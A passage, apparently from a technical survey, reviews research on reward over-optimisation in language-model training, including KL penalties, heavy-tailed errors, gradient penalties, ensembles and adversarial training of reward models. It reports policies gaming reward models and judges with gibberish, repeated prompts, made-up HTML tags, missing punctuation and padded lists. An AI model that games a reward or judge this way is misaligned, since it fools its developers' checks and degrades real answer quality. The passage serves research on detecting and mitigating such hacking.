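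Lamparth and colleagues show that the correction can push the policy towards another undesirable feature, an effect they call reward bias substitution. For example, suppose the true reward is quality, and the proxy reward is quality plus 0.5 times length, with each feature measured in standard deviations. A third feature, unwarranted confidence, affects neither reward. A developer then removes the length term.

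If the features are normally distributed under the reference policy, the optimal policy with β = 1 shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the proxy reward. Removing the length term therefore changes average quality and average confidence by −0.5 times their respective correlations with length. These correlations depend on the reference policy, so the table shows the effect of removing the term under four reference policies.

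| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | Success |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | Contaminated success |
| +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | Overcorrection |

The audit data come from elsewhere, so they are identical in all four cases. Any score computed from them is therefore identical too, even one that uses the true reward of every audited response. Lamparth and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no benchmark based only on audit data can distinguish the four outcomes.

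The proof relies on audit data that do not come from the reference policy, as is usual for public benchmarks. A developer who audited the reference policy's own outputs could measure the correlations in this example. But with a real reward model, optimisation moves the policy to outputs where the correlations may differ.

The team also produced the effect in training. They optimised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model, subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and repeated each setting with four random seeds.

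| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have considered the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and open-ended accuracy stayed at the original model's level, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes. The penalty was severe. At λ = 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points, while GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5 under a model of the same series in the gibberish experiments. The loss of accuracy is also much larger than the rise in confidence. Some of that loss may come from shortening the answers, which would be overcorrection as well as substitution.

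Published corrections can fail in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues used best-of-n with five reward models to re-evaluate a correction that reduces the correlation between reward and length. With all the prompts in one benchmark pooled, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. In three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original.

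They then surveyed 30 published mitigations for reward-model biases and found none with enough evidence to establish success. With five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting, and for two of those five the fall appeared in the team's own re-evaluation. Tests of another 12 reported an improvement in the optimised policy but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. Tests of the remaining 13 did not measure the change in the policy's true reward. The survey implies that the published tests could not have distinguished success from the alternatives, not that the methods fail.

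Lamparth and colleagues propose testing each correction to a reward model on the outputs a policy produces after optimisation. A developer would run best-of-n or brief reinforcement learning with both the original and the corrected reward model, starting from at least two reference policies of different lineages. The developer would then compare the outputs' correctness, length, stated confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), and report any change in the scale of the rewards.

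Sycophancy is on the list because it can be linked to response length. Eight language models gave 14,375 responses to people who had described their own bad behaviour. The responses that endorsed the behaviour were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for model and prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy, although the team found no significant change in sycophancy during their own training runs.

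A second proof shows that this kind of test can separate the four outcomes. This follows almost directly from the outcomes' definitions, provided the developer can measure every quantity in them. One of those quantities is true reward, so the test needs gold labels, with their costs and shared errors. The test also covers only the features on the developer's list, and the policy may have moved towards a feature that nobody measured.

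## Limiting how hard and how far the optimiser pushes

A developer who distrusts a reward model can restrict the optimiser instead of changing the model. The usual restriction in language-model training is the KL penalty. Early stopping is simpler. The developer ends training before the gold reward has fallen far, or goes back to a checkpoint from before that point.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

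Gao and colleagues repeated their PPO runs with several sizes of KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The size of the penalty did not change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. A larger penalty only made the run settle earlier, so they compare its effect to early stopping. Penalised runs also reached a higher proxy reward at the same divergence with no matching rise in gold reward, so the team left the penalty out of its other experiments.

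They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO already discourages large changes from a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the original one. This built-in restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, report something similar for image generators. A KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but at similar rewards, images from runs with and without the penalty had similar faults, such as missing backgrounds and recurring colours. They conclude that KL mainly changes how soon the faults appear, though they judged this by eye and give no figures for the penalised runs. Adding a second reward delayed the faults, but they returned with long enough training, so the paper still recommends early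 stopping.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and three colleagues trained policies to follow instructions from the AlpacaFarm collection and used early stopping in every run. Adding the penalty still raised the win rate of their 3-billion-parameter policy from 44 to 53 per cent, and two smaller policies also gained. The team searched for the best penalty strength, which slightly favours the penalised runs, but a gain of that size suggests that the equivalence between the penalty and early stopping depends on the set-up.

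### How heavy tails defeat the penalty

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy. Some policies then have an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs them:

1. Choose a high threshold t, and let q be the probability that an output of the reference policy scores above it.
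2. Raise the total probability of those outputs from q to c/t, where c is the desired gain in reward. Keep their relative proportions, and shrink the probability of every other output by a common factor.
3. The favoured outputs all score above t, so they contribute more than (c/t) · t = c to the average reward.
4. The KL divergence is at most (c/t) · log(1/q).
5. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of t. Raising t therefore drives the divergence to zero, while the gain stays at c or more.

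The table shows the KL divergence for c = 10 with a heavy (power-law) tail and a light (exponential) tail.

| Threshold t | New share of outputs above t | KL if q = 1/t³ | KL if q = exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

A larger β does not help, because a high enough t always makes the penalty negligible again. In the formula for the optimal policy π*, the normalising constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, this average is infinite for every β, so no optimal policy exists.

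In the last row, 99.999 per cent of outputs still occur in their original proportions, so the policy performs about as well as the reference policy in ordinary use. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the gold reward itself has a light tail, any gain in its average disappears as the divergence goes to zero. The argument applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, so one can reweight complete texts by their scores and then work out the next-token probabilities that would produce the reweighted distribution.

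The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case the gold reward might grow too. They are more pessimistic about runs in which the developer holds the divergence at a fixed level. Suppose the policy can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. Once exploits supply most of the reward, giving up some quality reduces the reward only slightly and leaves more of the fixed divergence for more extreme exploits.

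Such a policy would gain little from the open reward models that they tested. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would drift 13 nats from the language model and gain 0.02 points of reward.

The favourable result for light-tailed errors that are independent of quality also carries over. In that case, weakening the penalty raises an unbounded gold reward without limit, so the penalty is unnecessary. If light-tailed errors depend on quality, the theorems give no guarantee in either direction. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL regularisation alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far.

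### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

The construction works because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. In the table's first row, the favoured outputs become 100,000 times as probable, but the logarithm of 100,000 is only 11.5. A stronger penalty can use the ratio itself:

C(π) = average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over the outputs of π

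This is the coverage coefficient. The chi-squared divergence is (C − 1)/2, so penalising one also penalises the other. C is about 10,000 in the first row of the power-law example and 100,000 in the second, so the penalty now grows as the policy moves to more extreme outputs. But a tail that shrinks more slowly than 1/t² would defeat this penalty too.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prefer this divergence because it measures how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy π. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's outputs is e, its average error on π's outputs is at most e · √C. This follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, because the average error under π equals the average, under the reference policy, of the error multiplied by the probability ratio.

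A reward model with e = 0.1 could be perfect except for an error of 100 on outputs with a total probability of one in a million. A policy that produced those outputs a tenth of the time would have C ≈ 10,000. The average error on the policy's outputs would be 10, which is the limit, although its KL divergence would be only 1.06 nats.

The χPO method changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, which corresponds to using the KL and χ² penalties together. If rewards span a range R, the optimal policy makes no output more than 1 + R/β times as probable as before, up to a constant factor. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is exp(R/β). For R/β = 10, the two limits are 11 and about 22,000.

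In the earlier example, gibberish had a reference probability of one in a million and scored 40, while an ordinary answer scored 17. With a KL penalty and β = 1, the optimal policy almost always wrote gibberish. With the combined penalty and the same β, the probability of gibberish would rise only to about 21 in a million. The penalty would also limit the probability of an equally rare but excellent answer, so a developer who wants large improvements has to lower β, which weakens the protection.

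The guarantee for χPO limits how far its policy's true reward can fall below that of any other policy. With n preference comparisons and a suitable β, the shortfall is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is the other policy's coverage coefficient. Getting the same bound therefore takes 25 times as many comparisons when C is 100 as when C is 4. The bound for ordinary DPO depends on the worst coverage among all the policies it could learn, even when the data cover a good policy well. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that over-optimisation is caused partly by the algorithm and not only by missing data.

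The bound has a large constant that grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. The proof assumes that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy class includes the ideal policy. Choosing the best β requires knowing C, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this from data. They also prove that no method can achieve this kind of guarantee when labellers' preferences do not come from a single reward.

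### Staying within the reward model's data

A reward model is reliable on outputs like those it was trained on, which may differ from the outputs the reference policy tends to produce. For example, a developer may have downloaded the reward model or trained it on responses from several language models. The KL penalty can then discourage answers that the reward model scores accurately, merely because the reference policy rarely produces them.

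*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) constrains the policy using the behaviour distribution, which the training responses came from. Reinforcement learning can use a value function to estimate the reward that will follow from each possible next token. The method lowers this estimate for tokens that the behaviour distribution does not support, which makes training favour supported tokens. The paper proves that the resulting policy stays within the supported set, so the reward model does not have to score responses built from unsupported tokens.

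Unlike a divergence penalty, a support constraint does not limit how often a policy uses a response found in the training data. If a phrase opens 1 per cent of the training responses and the reward model rightly prefers it, a policy that always used it would stay within the support. If the reference policy used the phrase equally rarely, this would add 4.6 nats to the KL divergence. However, a response can be unfamiliar even when all its tokens are familiar. The one-sentence answer that earned a perfect score from Qwen-7B, for example, contained only ordinary words.

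Independent tests of the behaviour-supported method gave mixed results. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for its own method. With a 1-billion-parameter summariser, the behaviour-supported method raised the win rate from 21 per cent under ordinary training to 40 per cent. With a 3-billion-parameter summariser, it lowered the win rate from 90 per cent to 63 per cent, though the 63 per cent figure comes from a single run.

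### Steering towards flat optima

The limits so far depend on where the policy is relative to the reference policy or the data. Ackermann and colleagues instead look at the shape of the reward around the policy. They argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the proxy reward. For example, a judge model might give a wrong answer a high score because of an odd piece of formatting, but a low score if that formatting changes slightly. A policy that avoids narrow peaks should then stay where the reward is more accurate.

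Their argument starts from the known result that penalising the size of the training gradient favours flat maxima, where small changes to the policy's weights barely alter the average reward. At a flat maximum, similar outputs from the policy are unlikely to have very different proxy rewards. If the true reward changes gradually and similar outputs do have very different proxy rewards, the proxy must be wrong about some of them.

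The last step has an exact form. Suppose the true rewards of two outputs less than δ apart can differ by at most Lδ, and let P be the probability that the policy produces a pair this close whose proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. Then

excess loss ≥ 2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

The excess loss is the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's own outputs minus the true reward's loss on the same outputs. The Bradley-Terry function σ converts a difference in reward into a predicted preference. If K = 3 and Lδ = 0.5, the proxy gives a preference a probability above 95 per cent when the true probability is at most 62 per cent. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

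Steep differences between similar outputs prove that the proxy is wrong, but it can also be wrong where it is flat. The straight line fitted earlier to a curved reward has the same slope everywhere, so a gradient penalty would subtract the same amount at every point, and the optimiser would follow the same route past the true peak. The penalty might likewise fail to correct a reward model that steadily favoured longer answers.

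Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could even cause reward hacking if the proxy has flat but incorrect maxima, though they know of no such proxy. The attack on Skywork-1.5B described earlier may be an example, because its optimised tokens lay in an unusually broad high-reward region. The proof also assumes continuous outputs with normally distributed variation, whereas text is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance.

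In practice, the method maximises the proxy reward minus γ times the squared length of the policy gradient. A narrow peak has steep sides, so the penalty is large on the way up. If two bell-shaped peaks have the same height but one is a tenth as wide, the largest penalty on the way up is 100 times as great for the narrow one.

The exact gradient of this penalty would take a lot of computation, so the training program approximates it. It computes the policy gradient, moves the weights a small distance along it, and computes the gradient again using the same sampled responses. The difference between the two gradients measures how sharply the reward surface bends in that direction, and the update subtracts a multiple of this difference. In one mathematics experiment, the second calculation lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the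 responses took 7.4 seconds.

#### Resetting the reference

The reference resets described earlier flatten the optimum without an explicit gradient penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tracked a summariser through several resets. After each one, the gradient grew sharply and the reward climbed. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank. The largest drop in reward from random changes to the weights also shrank, as did the proxy's loss on the policy's current outputs, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter gold model. It was therefore important to keep training after the reward had stopped rising.

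Resets raised the gold-judged win rate from 62 to 78 per cent for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, from 69 to 76 for a 2.8-billion one, and from 54 to 70 for a 0.5-billion Qwen model. A 1.5-billion Qwen model, already at 82 per cent, did not improve. Resets did little for DPO. The team guesses that this is because DPO has no separate reward model, and so no narrow reward peaks to avoid.

#### Results with three kinds of reward

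The explicit penalty was tested on Qwen 2.5 models with rewards from a preference-trained reward model, rules, and a language model acting as judge. Results for the preference-trained reward model are win rates on AlpacaFarm, and results for the rules and the judge are accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Reward | Parameters | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
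|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Preference model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Preference model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

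Over-optimisation was clearest when the judge supplied the reward. The judge was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5, but without a penalty the policies learned to raise their scores by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. The larger policy ended up far less accurate than before training. In the smaller policy's run, the gradient grew as the exploitation began, which supports the link between steepness and error.

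The rules rewarded correct answers and correct formatting. Without a gradient penalty, the smaller policy concentrated on formatting, which was easier. On a harder mathematics set, training without the penalty kept raising accuracy on the easiest questions after step 250, while accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent. With the penalty, accuracy on the hardest questions rose to 16.2 per cent. Because the rules contain no learned score, these gains are better evidence that the penalty steadies training than that it limits over-optimisation.

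With the preference models, the gradient penalty helped most when the reward model was inaccurate. Resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model. The policies in these experiments had at most 3 billion parameters, and most of the preference results come from single runs.

### Discounting fragile judgements

Unlike a gradient penalty, which acts on the whole update, Ono and colleagues' method acts on individual responses. In methods such as GRPO, a response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the response more or less probable, so an error that flips the sign changes the probability in the wrong direction.

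Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how much the reward model would have to change before the sign flipped. The final linear layer of a typical reward model multiplies a response's features h by a list of weights w and adds a constant. The advantage of response j is then w · (h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. Changing w by a vector of length ε alters the advantage by at most ε times the length of h_j − h̄. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

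Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

where A_j is the advantage. A small Δ means that the response barely beats or trails the average although its features are unusual. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, which is its worst value if w can change by up to ε.

Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 0.5, but one lies 2 units from the average features and the other lies 10. Their values of Δ are 0.25 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first keeps 60 per cent of its advantage. The second has its advantage multiplied by −1, so training makes it less probable instead of more. The developer sets ε by choosing what fraction of the responses in each batch should have their advantages reversed. In one set of tests, the fraction was 40 per cent.

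The team compared how often the policies' responses beat human-written ones. The gold scorer was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the Pythia 1B and Qwen 1.5B policies, and GPT-4.1 Nano for Pythia 2.8B and Qwen 3B. Ordinary training used Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

| Task and policy | Before | Ordinary training | Behaviour-supported | SignCert-PO |
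|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO improved both policies on the instruction task, whereas ordinary training left both worse than they started. It took no more time per step than ordinary training, and its advantage was largest when the reward model was trained on few comparisons. The gold scorer was also used to choose every method's settings, so all the trained policies probably look somewhat better than they would in practice.

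For the smallest summariser, early stopping could not have matched SignCert-PO. Under ordinary training, the gold reward peaked at a drift of about 100 nats, and that peak was below SignCert-PO's final gold reward. SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty. With β = 0.001 the gold reward collapsed under both methods, while with β = 0.01 only ordinary training failed.

A score can be wrong without being fragile. If a reward model has a strong bias towards long answers, a padded answer can have a large Δ and keep nearly all its advantage. The method also ignores the size of errors, and a large error in one score can distort the advantages of other responses in the group. If four responses should score 1, 2, 3 and 2, the third is above average. If the reward model mistakenly gives the last one 20, the average rises to 6.5 and the third response falls below it.

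### Limits at the moment of selection

Best-of-n has a built-in limit because it can make no output more than n times as probable as it was before selection. Its coverage coefficient is therefore at most n, and by the earlier inequality the average error of the selected outputs is at most e · √n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that harm on this scale can occur, using a worst-case example in which best-of-n falls short of a good policy by at least about 0.17 · e · √n.

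The square root arises because a reward model that is accurate on average can be badly wrong about rare outputs. If its root-mean-square error is e, its error on a response with a probability of 3/n can be as large as e · √(n/3), and n draws include such a response at least 95 per cent of the time. With e = 0.1, the guaranteed shortfall is 0.17 for n = 100 and 1.7 for n = 10,000. Choosing a smaller n when selecting a response is therefore equivalent to stopping early.

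A gentler rule draws n outputs and picks one at random, giving higher-scoring outputs a better chance. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* extends this rule to several weighted scorers, which can be reward models or the log-probabilities that language models assign to the output. To set the weights, a developer scores a batch of outputs for each of a few hundred prompts with known answers, then adjusts the weights to maximise the average gold reward of the selected outputs.

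One test paired a vision-language model with an artificial proxy of adjustable accuracy. On its own, the model's most probable answer was right on 66 per cent of multiple-choice science questions. As the proxy became less accurate, calibration reduced its weight, so overall accuracy fell towards the model's own 66 per cent rather than towards the proxy's. When the proxy was right less than 40 per cent of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, its best weight was negative, because a proxy that reliably scores wrong answers higher can help rule them out.

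In a second test, four small language models scored one another's answers to school mathematics problems, and the weights on their scores were set using 200 problems. Picking the answer with the highest weighted score raised the accuracy of Gemma-3-1B from 44 to 63 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for the best ordinary best-of-n. For the strongest model, Phi-3.5-mini, this method did no better than best-of-n. The calibration needs gold labels for the specific task, and both tests used questions with definite answers.

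Quantilisers come from an older and more general line of work. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed them for agents whose objective omits things that people care about. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser picks an action at random from the top fraction p of a trusted distribution, ranked by score, instead of taking the action with the highest score. With p = 1 per cent, a developer could draw 1,000 outputs from the reference policy, keep the ten with the highest proxy rewards, and pick one at random.

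The rule makes no output more than 1/p times as probable as it was under the reference policy. If the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million outputs, a 1 per cent quantiliser causes one at most once in 10,000, however wrongly the proxy scores disasters. The quantiliser also has the highest average proxy reward of any policy that obeys the same cap, because it raises the probability of the best-scoring outputs to the cap and never produces the rest. But the guarantee is weak if the reference policy often causes disasters, and a severe enough disaster may be unacceptable even at one in 10,000.

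The right p also depends on errors that the developer cannot see. In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of responses were poor and erratically scored, a 1 per cent quantiliser would have an average gold reward of about 1.5, close to the best that any threshold achieves. Selecting from the top one in 4,200 would lower the average to −1.8.

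## Making the learned function harder to exploit

The restrictions described so far make a reward model's worst errors harder to reach but do not remove them. Developers can also change the score, for instance by combining several reward models or by retraining one on the outputs that exploit it.

### Scoring with several reward models

Reward models that differ only in their random seeds tend to give familiar responses similar scores and unfamiliar ones different scores. An ensemble makes use of this. Several models score each response, and a fixed rule combines the scores. Suppose three models score two answers to the same question:

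| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Answer B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

B has the higher mean because model 3's very high score outweighs the two low ones. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest of the three scores, and variance-penalised scoring subtracts a multiple of their variance from the mean. Both rank A first. This blocks an exploit if model 3 is wrong about B, but it rejects an outstanding answer if only model 3 scores B correctly.

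The models' scores also need a common zero point. Preference training determines only score differences, so one model could score every answer to a question 10 points higher than the others do. This offset wouldn't change how the mean ranks the answers, but the lowest score would always come from one of the other models. *Helping or Herding?* adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which keeps all the models' scores near zero.

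*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for averaging reward models from separate training runs. If two reward functions are close on the base model's outputs, policies optimised against them have similar expected rewards. The paper uses this bound to derive how quickly the average converges as the ensemble grows.

However, errors common to all the runs do not average out. In the earlier example, gold reward and noise both had a variance of 1, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses had an expected gold reward of 2.29. Averaging five models with independent errors would raise this to 2.96. If the models shared half of their error variance, averaging five would raise it only to 2.56, and averaging more could never raise it above 2.65.

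### Errors that every model shares

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of ensembles on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75 per cent of the time. Each ensemble contained five reward models trained on the same data with different seeds.

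With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold reward by about 30 per cent over single models, and by about 75 per cent when the labels were noisy. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation on noisy labels, but taking the lowest score or penalising variance among the scores did not.

PPO was a harder test, and without a KL penalty the two conservative rules reduced the decline in gold reward but did not remove it. A small penalty (coefficient 0.01) prevented the decline without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially reduced the gold reward the policy could achieve.

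*Helping or Herding?* reached a less favourable conclusion later in 2023, using preferences from people instead of a gold model. Its ensembles also had five members, which either shared one pretraining run or came from five separate runs. In best-of-n selection, summaries chosen by single reward models with 3 billion parameters beat those of the unoptimised policy 85.3 per cent of the time on average. Summaries chosen by an ensemble's mean score won 87.3 per cent of the time when the members shared pretraining and 90 per cent when they were pretrained separately.

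The mean usually did about as well as any other rule, and worst-case scoring generally did worse. On summaries, the conservative rules did slightly better than the mean only with the smaller reward models. This may be why the conservative rules worked so well for Coste and colleagues, whose main proxy reward models were even smaller.

During reinforcement learning, the reward from a larger evaluation model often fell when the policy was trained against a single reward model, but rarely when it was trained against an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models. However, the evaluation model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. The researchers found more over-optimisation when they used PaLM 2 as the judge, a language model that had not been trained on those data.

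They then identified five changes in the policies' writing that no ensemble prevented. Policies trained to be helpful began to answer in lists. About 8 per cent of the responses in the preference data had this format, compared with about half of the policies' answers after training against the ensemble. Policies trained to summarise well wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer claims to get wrong.

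The paper's explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The straight line fitted earlier to a curved reward is an extreme case, because its retrained copies agree exactly, which makes the variance penalty zero.

A test in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026) suggests that greater variety among the scorers doesn't solve this. Four language models from different developers, including the model being trained, judged solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes". Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

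Averaging log-probabilities is already a fairly conservative rule. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the solution scores the same as if all four had given 0.29. The policy therefore could not have earned a high reward by exploiting one judge while failing with another.

Ensembles also take more compute than a single reward model, because every member has to score every response. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three linear scoring layers on a single network and got a gold reward similar to that of three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) withstood reward hacking better than ensembles of linear layers. Both methods save compute by sharing a pretrained network, but this removes the variety that made separate pretraining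 more effective in *Helping or Herding?*.

### Training on the answers that divide reward models

A variance penalty is based on the assumption that responses tend to be bad when reward models score them very differently. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested this with two reward models and a gold model. Among ordinary responses, their measure of disagreement barely correlated with gold reward (−0.05), so penalising it would mostly add noise to training. Among responses from a policy trained to produce disagreement, the correlation was −0.70. They concluded that disagreement is more useful for finding exploits than for penalising every response.

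Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversarial policy by reinforcement learning to find responses that a target reward model R₁ scores highly and a second reward model R₂ scores badly. After rescaling both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the training program gives each response the reward

R₁ − λR₂

if R₁ is above the average for the original policy's answers to that prompt. Responses below that threshold always receive a lower reward than those above it.

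The weight λ in the reward R₁ − λR₂ has to be well above 1. Suppose one response scores 3 with R₁ and 1 with R₂, and another scores 1 and −0.5. With λ = 1, the rewards are 2 and 1.5, so the policy would learn to write the first response, which both models score above average. With λ = 10, the rewards are −7 and 6, so it would learn to write the second. When λ was set to 1 in the paper's experiments, the share of attacks that met its strict test of success fell from 93 to 16 per cent.

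The attack worked on three reward models among the best on RewardBench. The table shows how often human annotators judged the higher-reward response to be the worse one, both for the attack and for a policy trained too long against the same reward model.

| Target reward model | Ordinary over-optimisation | Adv-RM | Example of an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% | Repeating the prompt |
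| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 79% | Leaving out punctuation |

Each model had a different weakness, and attacks on one transferred weakly or not at all to the others. The measured success rate also depended on the judge, and was only 24 per cent for the Llama-Nemotron attacks when the judge was a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Bukharin and colleagues warn that such responses may also fool language-model judges.

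To repair a reward model, one team keeps the adversarial responses with unusually high disagreement. Each becomes the rejected half of a new training pair, and an ordinary response with an above-average score becomes the preferred half, so nobody has to label the pairs. The team adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, trains a new reward model from scratch, and attacks it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

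The adversarial responses serve the same purpose as an EBM's negative samples. EBM training raises the energy of everything the sampler finds, but here a response becomes a negative only if a second reward model, R₂, scores it badly. This selection should spare some of the real improvements that conservative objective models penalise, although a good response that R₂ undervalues can still become a negative.

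The benefit appeared mainly in longer training. In tests with a gold model, policies trained against the repaired reward model peaked only slightly higher than before, but lost less afterwards. With human preference data, the policy stayed better than the original model for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary training. The reward model's score on RewardBench rose only from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have missed most of the gain in robustness.

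Two rounds of Adv-RM tripled the computation, from 224 to 672 hours on an A100 processor. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, possibly because the adversarial responses were too similar to one another. The method also has the main weakness of ensembles. If both reward models give a bad response a high score, the adversarial policy is not rewarded for finding it.

### New labels for the policy's outputs

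Fresh labels can expose errors that all the existing reward models share, and they are most informative in the region the optimiser has reached. In the straight-line example, a hundred labels between 0 and 1 could not reliably reveal the curve. The optimiser follows the line to x = 4, where a single label would differ from the line's prediction by about 30 times the usual label error. A quadratic refitted to all the data, including that label, would peak close to the true optimum.

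Preference training responds strongly to such evidence because misranked pairs carry the most weight in each update. However, comparing two answers that share an exploit provides little evidence about it. If the current policy always answers in lists, the format's effect on the score cancels when the loss compares two of its answers, so the new labels cannot lower the score of lists. Comparisons from earlier rounds, when only some of the answers were lists, still provide evidence about the format. That may be one reason why comparisons from every round worked much better than the latest ones alone in the four-round experiment described earlier.

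Retraining a reward model requires labels, which a gold model supplied cheaply in that experiment but which would cost more to collect from people. It also takes computation. Huang and colleagues, who developed the R2M method, consider it prohibitive to retrain a whole reward model at every iteration.

A low-compute substitute retrains only the scoring layer, using the reward model's own scores to decide which responses count as preferred. The table compares it with a frozen reward model and with R2M, which also uses the policy's hidden states. All the policies were trained with GRPO.

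| | Frozen reward model | Scoring layer retrained | R2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Qwen policy, 3 billion parameters | 22.7% | 23.5% | 25.8% |
| Dialogue, Llama policy, 8 billion | 29.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia policy, 2.8 billion | 75.2% | 67.0% | 81.0% |

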